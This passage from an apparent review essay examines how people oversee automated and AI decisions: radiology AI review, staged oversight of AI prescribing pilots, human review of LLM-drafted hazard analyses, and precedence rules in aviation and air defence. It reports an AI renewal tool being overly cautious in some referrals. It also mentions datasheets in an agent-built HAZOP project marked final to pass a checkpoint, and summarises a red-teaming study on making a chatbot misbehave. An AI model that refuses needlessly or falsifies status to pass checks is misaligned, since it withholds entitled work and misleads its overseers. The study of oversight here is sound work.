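A review procedure can unintentionally favour one side. In the Dutch study, a missed finding counted only if two radiologists in turn accepted it. The hospitals rejected 7 of the 47 findings as not unequivocally present, so the original report stood when there was doubt. The Swedish MASAI trial did the reverse for its highest-risk mammograms, where radiologists were to recall the woman unless they saw an obvious false positive.

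If missing a tumour does much more harm than a needless follow-up scan, then under the threshold rule for raising an alarm, "not unequivocally present" is far too strict a standard. This conclusion rests on argument, because no trial described so far changed only the rule for doubtful cases. Some organisations may prefer to decide in advance whose answer will stand, especially where nobody has time for a second look.

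### Recording reasons and reporting back

The first radiologist in the Dutch study gave no reasons for dismissing cases, which kept the review fast. But some disagreements may have come more from the wording of the report than from the image. In a sample of 529 reports from the disputed cases, 17.8% used vague phrases such as "known extensive disease", which the software could not match to a specific finding. Unless reviewers give reasons, a hospital can't tell whether to improve the AI, the program that reads the reports, or the reports. The head-scan auditors gave a reason for 64 of the AI's 69 false alarms. Besides movement, the main causes were tumours and calcified structures that looked like blood.

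The Mayo Clinic has built the recording of disagreements into its software. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 AI tools there, mostly for outlining organs or processing images, that together run more than 10,000 times a week. For four of them, radiologists can click to accept a result, send it for correction or reject it. Staff can also report an error. The system sorts these reports by severity, technicians look for the cause, and the person who reported the error hears when it has been fixed.

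These records are incomplete, because radiologists can use a result without clicking anything. They can also be wrong, as when one new user mistakenly clicked on one tool's results while working with another. The radiologists interviewed by Chow and colleagues said it was hard to get coworkers to record errors consistently, because this adds to their work, and that they lacked time for monitoring in general.

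Telling reviewers that a software problem has been fixed also doesn't tell them whether their own judgement was right. *From Revisions to Insights*, a study of radiology reports, used a language model to turn the differences between versions of a report into feedback. The model found an average of 2.98 differences in each artificial test report, compared with 2.43 for human raters, and the two counts were fairly strongly correlated (*r* = 0.778). This suggests that software could produce much of the feedback, but not that the feedback helps anyone read images better.

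Individual outcomes may not be enough. In the experiment with 60 fictitious patients, physicians saw every outcome immediately and still believed in a meaningless label. They might have learned more from totals. An arbitrator could receive a yearly count of how often they overruled the AI and how many of those patients turned out to be ill, next to the same figures for overruling a colleague. In breast screening, these figures would take years to complete.

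### Oversight that loosens by stages

Reviewing every case is expensive, so some organisations begin with full review and reduce it later. In October 2026, the US state of Utah began a pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the software can choose from eight creams and other topical medicines. For the first 100 patients, a physician must check every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. The next 400 patients get their prescriptions immediately, and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, the physician checks only a monthly sample of at least 10%. The state's medical licensing board chooses a physician to oversee the reviews.

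Nolla has to report how often the physicians agree with the AI, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. An earlier Utah pilot shows how much that figure depends on how it is calculated. In that pilot, Doctronic's AI decides whether to renew existing prescriptions, and physicians employed by the company review its decisions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% to a physician, who agreed that this was appropriate in 69% of those cases and found the AI overly cautious in the rest.

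Overall agreement was therefore about 85%, and more than half of the disagreements were about excessive caution. An unnecessary referral to a doctor is usually less serious than an unsafe renewal, so the average alone would be misleading. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires separate agreement rates for approvals and denials. Doctronic also rates the disagreements by medical risk. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that none of those reported in the early months was rated above "minor-to-moderate".

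Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure for renewals, with at least one of two physicians approving 97% of all recommended renewals. The second physician reviewed a case when the first wanted more information before approving. This procedure can only raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. If a second physician had also checked a sample of those, they might have disagreed with some of the approvals.

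Oversight of a third company, Legion Health, loosens only after physicians agree with more than 98% of its AI's first 250 psychiatric prescription renewals, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. That allows at most four disagreements. An AI with a long-run disagreement rate of 3% would still pass by luck about one time in eight.

Small early stages also provide little evidence about rare harms. If none of Nolla's first 100 patients receives a harmful prescription, the true rate could be as high as 3%. Later, the checks become too sparse to catch problems quickly. Suppose the AI writes 500 prescriptions in a month and five are wrong. A physician who checks 50 at random has only about a 40% chance of seeing one of the five. The advocacy group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that review under such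 plans becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That risk may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would be harder to defend for drugs with dangerous side effects.

Staged plans also need a rule for tightening oversight again, since an AI can get worse after it has passed its early tests. Two newer Utah pilots, for prescription renewals and pelvic floor therapy, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. The regulators could decide with more confidence if physicians had judged some cases before seeing the AI's recommendation, because the physicians' agreement with the AI would then be independent evidence that it was right.

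## Can people review an AI-written hazard analysis?

Language models now draft hazard analyses for cars, chemical plants and medical equipment. A hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, and it produces a long list. A physician reviewing an acne prescription judges a single decision, but an engineer reviewing a hazard analysis can approve every entry without learning whether the list is complete.

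### What engineers produce

A fault tree starts from one failure and works backwards to its causes. The example in *An introduction to fault tree analysis* starts with a fire protection system that fails to respond to a fire. One branch below it is a water deluge system that fails to activate. The branches end at failures of single components.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers make a table of the ways each part or step could fail and what would follow. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* explains that they then assess each failure by its severity, how often it occurs and how easily someone would detect it. They deal with the worst risks first.

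Chemical plants use hazard and operability studies (HAZOP). A team divides the plant into sections called nodes and asks what would happen at each one if the flow, pressure or temperature departed from the design. For example, a blocked outlet could raise the pressure in a reactor until the reactor bursts, so the team might recommend a relief valve.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding unsafe commands as well as broken parts. A car's software might brake too late, or stop braking too soon, even when every component works as designed.

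### Why a list is harder to check

Missing hazards are harder to catch in a hazard analysis than false entries, which an engineer can see and question. Like the students whose flight simulator gave no alert, the reviewer has to notice the problem without a prompt. A missing hazard is also usually the worse error, because nobody will design a safeguard against it. Reviewers get poor feedback on these errors, since a missing hazard may stay unnoticed until it causes an accident.

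*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice such gaps. In one experiment, experienced mechanics saw a fault tree for a car that won't start. One group saw seven branches, including "all other problems", and estimated how many of 100 breakdowns belonged to each. Another group saw the tree without three of the branches. Mechanics who noticed the gap should have moved the missing breakdowns into "all other problems". But the main result was that people were "quite insensitive" to what the tree left out. They also gave a problem more weight when the tree split it into two branches, so an AI draft that spreads one hazard over several entries might make it seem more important.

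In a follow-up, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't fully adjust for the missing branches. The participants were estimating frequencies, though, so an engineer whose task is to find gaps may do better.

Reviewers also have no agreed set of correct answers to check against, because competent engineers can disagree about whether a scenario is credible or how serious it is. In *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two safety engineers independently checked each of 3,000 automotive hazard cases and agreed on about 90% of the entries. They might have agreed less if they had written their own analyses from scratch, since both were checking ones that other engineers had already written.

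### How well language models do

An AI agent can now draft a hazard analysis for a whole plant. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) describes a HAZOP of an ammonia plant with 16 nodes, 67 deviations from normal operation and 72 scenarios. The agent rated 59 of 104 risks as high or very high. No HAZOP team has reviewed the analysis, and each entry is marked "proposed". Such labels can be unreliable, however. A reviewer of the same project found equipment datasheets marked as final to pass a checkpoint, although the rules required them to remain drafts until someone had checked them.

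The cases that Wu and colleagues collected provide a much larger test. All involve a car that accelerates when it shouldn't, in different traffic situations. Nine language models had to describe the hazard and rate how severe it is, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver could control it. A standard table converts the three ratings into a safety level, which determines how strict the design requirements are.

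The models usually identified who was at risk but did badly on the safety level. Their best macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights rare and common levels equally, was 0.261. The researchers wrote a few simple rules for comparison, such as giving any accident with a pedestrian the highest severity. These rules beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on controllability and 5 of the 18 on the safety level.

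Asking the models to write out their reasoning made one dangerous error more common. Of the cases that needed special safety requirements, the models rated 14.9% as needing none when they didn't write out their reasoning, and 41.0% when they did. An engineer reviewing those wrong ratings would also have seen more reasoning that supported them.

Wu and colleagues call the models' hazard descriptions plausible, but a plausible description can leave out a lot. The best score for the chain of events leading to the accident was only 0.20 out of 1. In one example, the engineers wrote that the car surged on a downhill road and hit a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a straight road and left out the distance. The printed scenario doesn't mention a slope, so the model may not have been given this detail. A reviewer who knows the road could add the slope, but the model's sentence would look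 complete to anyone else.

Other tools try to prevent omissions by making the AI fill in a form. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that creates four slots for every command, one for each way a command can be unsafe. The model must fill each slot with a hazard or explain why none applies. This stops the model from skipping a slot, but the model also writes the list of controllers and commands that the tool uses to create the slots. If the model leaves out the emergency stop button, the tool won't create any slots for it. It therefore makes sense for an engineer to check that list first, since it is much shorter than the finished analysis.

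Links to evidence make entries easier to check. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a tool that builds scenarios from NASA's collection of aviation incident reports, so an analyst can trace a scenario to real events. The links help reviewers find false entries more than missing ones, because a hazard that nobody has reported has no report to link to. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, argues that a list produced by a single prompt is hard to review systematically, and has built a tool with checkpoints where engineers intervene.

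Experts often judge these drafts favourably. In the National Reactor Innovation Center's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), they considered an AI-written chapter of a nuclear safety analysis an acceptable first draft and expected it to save work. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues compared worksheets by four older models, including GPT-4o, with an expert's, and all four had similarity scores above 86%. But a worksheet with a high similarity score can still omit a scenario that would destroy the plant.

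### A model of the reviewer's blind spots

In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that the main danger of an AI draft is what it keeps engineers from considering. The argument uses a model of coverage, the share of real hazards that end up in the final analysis. In the model's main example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and an AI finds 65%.

If there are 100 hazards, the AI's draft contains 65 and misses 35. An engineer whose abilities were unaffected by the draft would find 85% of those 35, or about 30. Siddique describes four mechanisms that reduce this number.

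| Mechanism | Effect on the reviewer | Share remaining | Missing hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | Looks mainly within the draft's categories | 0.8 | 23.8 |
| Attention allocation | Spends most effort checking entries, not searching for new ones | 0.3 | 7.1 |
| Confidence asymmetry | Drops some findings that conflict with the AI | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Time compression | Gets less time because the AI works quickly | 0.6 | 3.0 |

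The final analysis contains 68 hazards (65 + 3), 17 fewer than the engineer would have found alone. Most of the loss is due to attention.

Let *H* be the engineer's coverage, *A* the AI's coverage, *k* the number of engineers, and *m* the product of the four shares, 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.1008. The model gives a formula for each of four ways of working.

| Way of working | Coverage | Siddique's result |
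|---|---|---|
| Engineers review the AI's draft | *A* + (1 − *A*)[1 − (1 − *mH*)ᵏ] | 0.68 |
| Engineers and AI work separately, then merge their lists | 1 − *rs* − (1 − *r*)(1 − *H*)ᵏ(1 − *A*) | 0.88 |
| AI does only auxiliary work, such as formatting | *H*(1 − *xy*) | 0.84 |
| Engineer works first, then the AI suggests additions | *H* + (1 − *H*)*g*(1 − *p*)*A* | 0.90 |

In the formula for separate work, *r* is how strongly errors are correlated (0.3) and *s* is the chance of a shared blind spot (0.4), so everyone misses the same 12% of hazards (0.3 × 0.4). For auxiliary work, *x* is the chance that the AI's part interferes with the analysis (0.03) and *y* is the share of hazards this would affect (0.5), so coverage is 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) = 0.837.

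When the engineer works first, *g* is the share of the AI's useful suggestions that the engineer accepts (0.7). The AI may anchor on the engineer's list, as GPT-4 did on doctors' diagnoses, and *p* is the share of the AI's contribution lost to this anchoring (0.3). Coverage is then 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.898.

### Checking the calculations

The comparison between 0.68 and 0.88 is unfair, because it sets one engineer reviewing a draft against three engineers working separately. With one engineer in each arrangement, the calculations are:

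- draft review: 0.65 + 0.35 × (0.1008 × 0.85) = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.0857 = 0.680
- separate work: 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15 × 0.35 = 1 − 0.12 − 0.037 = 0.843

With three engineers, they are:

- draft review: 0.65 + 0.35 × (1 − 0.9143³) = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.236 = 0.732
- separate work: 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 = 1 − 0.12 − 0.001 = 0.879

Separate work still comes out ahead, but by about 15 or 16 points instead of 20.

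The result of 0.843 can't be right, because it is lower than the 0.85 the engineer achieves alone, and adding the AI's list to the engineer's can't remove hazards. The formula subtracts the shared blind spots without adjusting the engineer's own coverage to match. If the AI finds nothing (*A* = 0), the formula gives 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.775 instead of 0.85. The draft-review formula leaves out shared blind spots, so comparing the two results makes separate work look worse than it should. Without shared blind spots, one engineer working separately would reach 1 − 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.948.

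Siddique also calculates how good the AI must be before reviewing its draft is as good as having the engineer work alone, and gives a threshold of 0.74. But at *A* = 0.74, the formula gives a coverage of only 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.0857 = 0.762. To find the correct threshold, set coverage equal to 0.85:

*A* + (1 − *A*) × 0.0857 = 0.85

*A* = (0.85 − 0.0857) / (1 − 0.0857) = 0.836

The AI therefore has to find about 84% of hazards, nearly as many as the engineer. If it found 90%, draft review would reach 0.91, almost the same as the 0.92 for an engineer who worked first. The case against draft review is thus strongest for weak models, and nobody has measured what share of real hazards the best current models find.

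Time pressure matters more than the results for the four arrangements suggest. Siddique states that it also affects the first pass of an engineer who works before the AI, but the formula omits this effect. If the engineer gets 60% of the usual time and coverage falls in proportion, as in the draft-review formula, the first pass finds 0.6 × 0.85 = 51% of hazards. The AI's suggestions raise this to 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.67, slightly below the 0.68 for draft review. Having engineers work first may therefore bring no gain over draft review if the organisation also cuts their hours.

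### What the model leaves out

Siddique chose the parameters to be plausible and acknowledges that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The result depends heavily on them. For draft review to match the engineer working alone, the reviewer would have to find 20 of the 35 missing hazards, or 57%. In the model, the reviewer finds 3, or 9%.

The assumption about attention is especially questionable. A reviewer who spends 30% of the effort searching for new hazards may find more than 30% as many, because the obvious ones tend to come first. If that reviewer found 60% as many, draft review would reach 0.71, still well below 0.85. The model also multiplies the four effects as if they were independent, although a reviewer may neglect new hazards because time is short.

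More fundamentally, the model ignores false hazards. It assumes that the reviewer keeps every real hazard in the draft, but it doesn't penalise wrong entries. A draft with 65 real hazards and 200 imaginary ones would score the same as one with only the 65 real ones, even though the reviewer would spend hours on the imaginary ones and the company might pay for needless safeguards. The model also ignores wrong ratings. In one of the car cases, a model underestimated how well the driver could avoid someone crossing the road 33 metres ahead, and that rating alone moved the case from the second-lowest safety level, B, to the highest, D.

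*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about AI help with laboratory hazards. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI notices 70%, and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards, so together they catch 94%. A tired researcher who notices half the hazards would reach 85% with the AI's help. On this view, it is a mistake to reject an AI for missing 30% of hazards, and false alarms are a minor nuisance compared with missed hazards.

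The two models differ mainly in how much the AI's answer reduces a person's ability to find what the AI missed. Radpour's calculation is the draft-review formula for one person with *m* = 1, which means no reduction. With Siddique's value of 0.1008, the same researcher and AI would catch only 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1008 × 0.8 = 72%. Radpour recognises that people may defer to the AI and recommends measuring joint detection and how much errors overlap. The evidence on automation bias makes *m* = 1 unlikely for someone reviewing a finished draft, but it doesn't support any particular lower value.

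### The missing experiment

Engineers have not yet run the experiment that would settle this question, comparing colleagues who start from an AI draft with colleagues who first work alone. In most studies, experts grade what the AI wrote. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), two analysts judged a model's answers about a water heater, and in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, system experts reviewed an analysis of a portable water plant. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) compared three ways of using ChatGPT to analyse automatic emergency braking, from a single request to repeated exchanges with the experts. The three ways differed in how much the experts interacted with ChatGPT, not in whether they completed their own analysis first.

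Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) came closer to the engineer-first arrangement in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, where they used four language models to look for failures missing from an expert analysis of radiotherapy planning software. But such a study can't show whether the order made a difference unless it also includes a group that started from the AI's list.

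*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment outside engineering in which 71 people were asked to make a shopping chatbot misbehave. Their success rate rose from 4.0% without AI help to 14.2% with it, and they tried a wider range of attacks. But the AI's suggestions could also narrow what participants tried next, and participants often accepted its assessments and draft reports with few changes.

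A test with engineers could use a system whose hazards are well known from past accidents. Researchers would remove ten known hazards from an otherwise good AI draft, add some false ones, and randomly assign engineers to review the draft, to do their own analysis before seeing it, or to work without AI. Every group would need the same number of engineers and the same total hours. Siddique's parameters predict that a reviewer would find about one of the ten missing hazards. An engineer working alone should find eight or nine, so a fairly small experiment could detect the difference.

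The researchers should also count how many false hazards each group accepted, how many real ones it rejected, and how serious the missed ones were. A group that found fewer hazards but caught every potentially fatal one might have done the better analysis. To learn why reviewers miss hazards, the researchers could record which hazards reviewers thought of and later dropped. That would show whether reviewers never thought of a hazard or were reluctant to contradict the AI.

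### Estimating what is still missing

Separate lists also let an organisation estimate how many hazards both the engineer and the AI missed, which none of these formulas captures. Suppose the engineer lists 85 hazards and the AI lists 65, with 55 on both lists. The engineer found 55 of the AI's 65, or about 85%. If the engineer found the same share of all hazards, there are about 100 in total. The merged list contains 85 + 65 − 55 = 95, so about five are probably still missing. This estimate isn't possible when the engineer reviews an AI draft, because the engineer has already seen the AI's entries.

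The estimate will be too low if the engineer and the AI tend to overlook the same hazards. Someone must also decide when two differently worded entries describe the same hazard. When Tetteh and colleagues first compared analyses by different models, their software reported total disagreement because the models had used different names for the same controllers. Comparing words instead helped, but it still missed many matches that comparing meanings detected. An organisation that overlooks such matches will underestimate the overlap and overestimate the number of missing hazards.

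## What if there is no time to review a disagreement?

A screening programme can send a disputed mammogram to a panel, but the crews of two airliners on a collision course have about half a minute to act, and a missile crew may have a minute to decide whether to fire. That is too little time for a second review, so organisations decide beforehand which source people must follow when two conflict (a precedence rule). Whoever writes the rule has to judge how reliable each source usually is, because nobody will have time to judge the particular case.

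### Two crews, two instructions

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates whether any of them will come too close. The crew first hears "traffic, traffic". If the danger persists, they hear an instruction to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory, 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The system applies fixed rules that engineers wrote rather than learning from data, so it isn't AI in the modern sense.

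On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs what happened.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
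| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev crew begin to descend and hear "climb, climb"; the Boeing crew hear "descend, descend" |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 22 | The Boeing crew hear "increase descent" |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their descent by radio, but the controller doesn't notice the message |
| 8 | The Tupolev crew hear "increase climb" |

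The Boeing crew followed the system and the Tupolev crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

The controller in Zurich was working alone at two desks with two radio frequencies while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone system and the on-screen warning of conflicts, and the controller didn't know the warning was off. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through by phone.

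One person in the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no assigned duties on this flight, questioned the descent and pointed out that the system said "climb". The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "descend?" Nobody pursued the question. The investigators suggest that the instructor trusted controllers more than the system, or didn't know that the other crew would normally receive the opposite advisory.

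Following the controller was not an obviously bad choice. The investigators conclude that the controller's instruction to descend would still have prevented the collision if the system had not reacted. If both crews had followed the system, the aircraft would normally have moved apart. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed the system.

The system can reverse its advisories when a crew does the opposite of what it should. One condition for a reversal is that the aircraft have already crossed in altitude and are more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two aircraft descended too close together to meet the conditions.

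### Why the system takes precedence over the controller

The rules in force in 2002 were contradictory. International procedures let pilots use their own judgement about an advisory. The Tupolev's operations manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but elsewhere it described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions. The crew also had no simulator training with the system.

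There had been warnings before the collision. *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter to governments from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, mentions a near miss over Japan in January 2001 that injured passengers and crew. (ACAS stands for airborne collision avoidance system.) EUROCONTROL (2002), the European air traffic organisation, had prepared a safety bulletin describing five inadequate responses to advisories, including one where the controller's instruction contradicted the advisory, but the collision happened before the bulletin came out.

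In October 2002, the German investigators recommended that pilots follow the advisory whatever the controller says. ICAO had advised this in its training guidance since 1997 and later made it a requirement in its operating procedures. The UK CAA's version, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to respond immediately and follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless this would endanger the aircraft.

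The opposite rule, that crews must obey the controller whenever the controller and the system disagree, would not have prevented the collision at Überlingen. The Tupolev crew would have descended, as they did. The controller had not told the Boeing crew to manoeuvre, so they would have followed the system and descended too. To prevent this, the rule would also have had to forbid crews to leave their assigned altitude without permission, which would have made the system almost useless.

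The system also has better information at that moment. As ICAO points out, the controller may not know that the crew has received an advisory. At Überlingen, the controller could not have seen the Boeing descending until the radar screen updated 16 seconds after the advisory. Controllers must stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reports an advisory, but this depends on the report reaching them. The Boeing crew took 23 seconds to report theirs, because the copilot was returning to his seat and the frequency was busy. The investigators therefore also recommended sending advisories to controllers automatically.

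Ignoring a necessary advisory can kill everyone on board, while obeying a needless one usually means only that the crew climbs or descends briefly, tells the controller and returns to the assigned altitude.

Two other encounters illustrate the difference. Learmount describes a Boeing 767 whose crew followed the controller's instruction to climb instead of an advisory to descend. The other crew climbed as their own advisory required, and the aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. EUROCONTROL (2007) reports a case in which the controller told a Boeing 737 crew to climb, but they followed an advisory to descend. The other crew also followed their advisory, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically and 1.6 nautical miles horizontally. Two encounters with different starting positions can't show how much the rule reduces risk, but they are consistent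 with the explanation of why it should.

Warnings that the aircraft is about to hit the ground or enter dangerous wind shear take precedence over the system's advisories, and the system gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet. It also can't detect aircraft without a working transponder, the radio device that answers its signals. The rule is safe partly because engineers and regulators have specified where it doesn't apply.

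### The Patriot cases

Deferring to a machine had the opposite result in Iraq in 2003. The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies objects on radar and, as MIT Technology Review describes, shows the results to operators as icons. Like the collision avoidance system, it wasn't modern AI.

Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, in separate incidents during the invasion, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that the system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had 60 seconds to decide.

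A friendly aircraft should identify itself by answering a coded radio signal. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, the US military concluded that the Tornado's equipment for this was faulty and that the Patriot crew followed existing procedures when they fired in what they believed was self-defence. The Defense Science Board put part of the blame on those procedures, because the Patriot system was largely automatic and the military had trained operators to trust the software.

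The board considered this approach suitable for a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles. Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software had mistaken one flight in 4,500 for a missile, operators would have seen as many false alarms as real missiles. Two of the 11 engagements in the board's summary were against friendly aircraft. Real missiles were rare, as cancers are in breast screening, where low prevalence makes most flags false. But a Patriot crew may respond to a flag by launching a missile.

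The collision avoidance system doesn't depend on deciding who is hostile, and its advisories go to both crews, so that each helps the other. The pilot of the Tornado had no part in the Patriot crew's decision. Pilots can also return to their assigned altitude after following an advisory, whereas a missile launch can't be reversed.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. A rule that the operator's judgement takes precedence would not be enough, though, because an operator who sees only an icon has little basis for rejecting the software's classification. Operators need other information, but the coded identification signals worked very poorly, and links to other radars were so weak that a Patriot unit could be "very much alone". The board therefore also called for changes to the software, displays and training.

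More human control can also make operators respond too slowly when many missiles arrive at once. A commander could change the rule to suit the threat, with largely automatic firing during a mass attack and independent confirmation when many friendly aircraft are flying. But the board expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time, when neither rule would be safe for every target.

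People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. A rule that always favours people would not have stopped the US warship Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### Nine thousand people and an unidentified aircraft

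A rule that leaves the decision to an operator works only if the operator can tell good advice from bad under time pressure. Laboratory research on automation bias began with cockpit tasks, but few experiments have tested military decisions. For the largest, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

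Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds without a time limit, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right.

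People switched their answer in 23% of rounds with advice. Their rate of switching after AI advice varied with their background in AI, which the researchers measured by asking what they had heard about AI, what they knew about it and which AI tools they had used. The table gives the researchers' estimates of the chance of switching.

| Measure of AI background | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
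|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, people with no background in AI distrust it, those with a little background trust it too much, and those with the most rely on it about as much as they should.

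The evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for the fall. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, so the data provide little evidence about experts. The 16% for the combined measure also seems to be an extrapolation. The published coefficients give that figure for a score of 1.0, but the highest score anyone had was 0.86. At that score, the coefficients give about 19%.

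It is also unclear what level of background goes with the most switching. In the unadjusted data, switching peaks at a background score of about 0.2, close to the average participant's. In the statistical model, it peaks at about 0.42, higher than most participants scored. A military that wanted to identify its most trusting operators would get different answers from the two curves.

The share of switches that led to the right answer is better evidence of good judgement than the switching rate, because switching isn't a mistake when the advice is right. Among people who had done poorly during practice, that share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

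Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice round right switched after 18% of the AI's suggestions, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. The best performers also switched more often for an AI that had completed extensive testing (about 20%) than for one still in testing (16%), while the worst performers hardly distinguished between the two.

### Cadets and civilians

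Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. Kahn and colleagues tested this by giving the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), and the civilians did so in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%).

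These percentages include cases where people had already given the same wrong answer as the AI, so they had nothing to switch. During practice, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%. If their first answers were as accurate in the main task as in practice, the cadets gave up about 11% of their correct answers after wrong advice, and the civilians about 35%.

But the civilians' 52% is barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser who might know better, so the civilians may have followed wrong advice because they couldn't do the task, rather than because they trusted AI too much. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

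Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI, averaging 0.41 for AI background compared with 0.25 for the civilians. But once the researchers accounted for whether people were cadets or civilians, a stronger AI background did not significantly reduce the chance of following wrong advice. The statistical curve from the earlier survey would put a score of 0.41 near the peak of reliance, although the two studies weighted the score differently.

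The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were all at one American academy, earned a little course credit for taking part, and did the task three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI far more familiar. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign cadets to receive it before or after the experiment.

One result suggests that the cadets had better judgement than comparable civilians. Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when an adviser, human or AI, had completed extensive testing as when it was still in testing. The civilians switched almost equally often in both cases. A cadet who considers whether a system has passed its tests may be better prepared for a new one, if the tests resemble the war in which the military uses it.

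The paper also reports underreliance, meaning rejection of correct advice, in about 45% of rounds in both groups, but this figure probably counts many good decisions. The analysis has 516 rounds, nearly all of the roughly 524 easier rounds that would have had AI advice (five for each of 236 cadets, with advice in four of the nine conditions). It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right and kept the answer after seeing that the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

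### From a survey to a missile battery

Survey experiments are good at isolating causes. Horowitz and Kahn could give thousands of people the same images and change only whether the advice came from an AI or a person, which no air force could do in combat. If people switch their answers more often when told that a system is well tested, the description probably caused the difference, because it was assigned at random.

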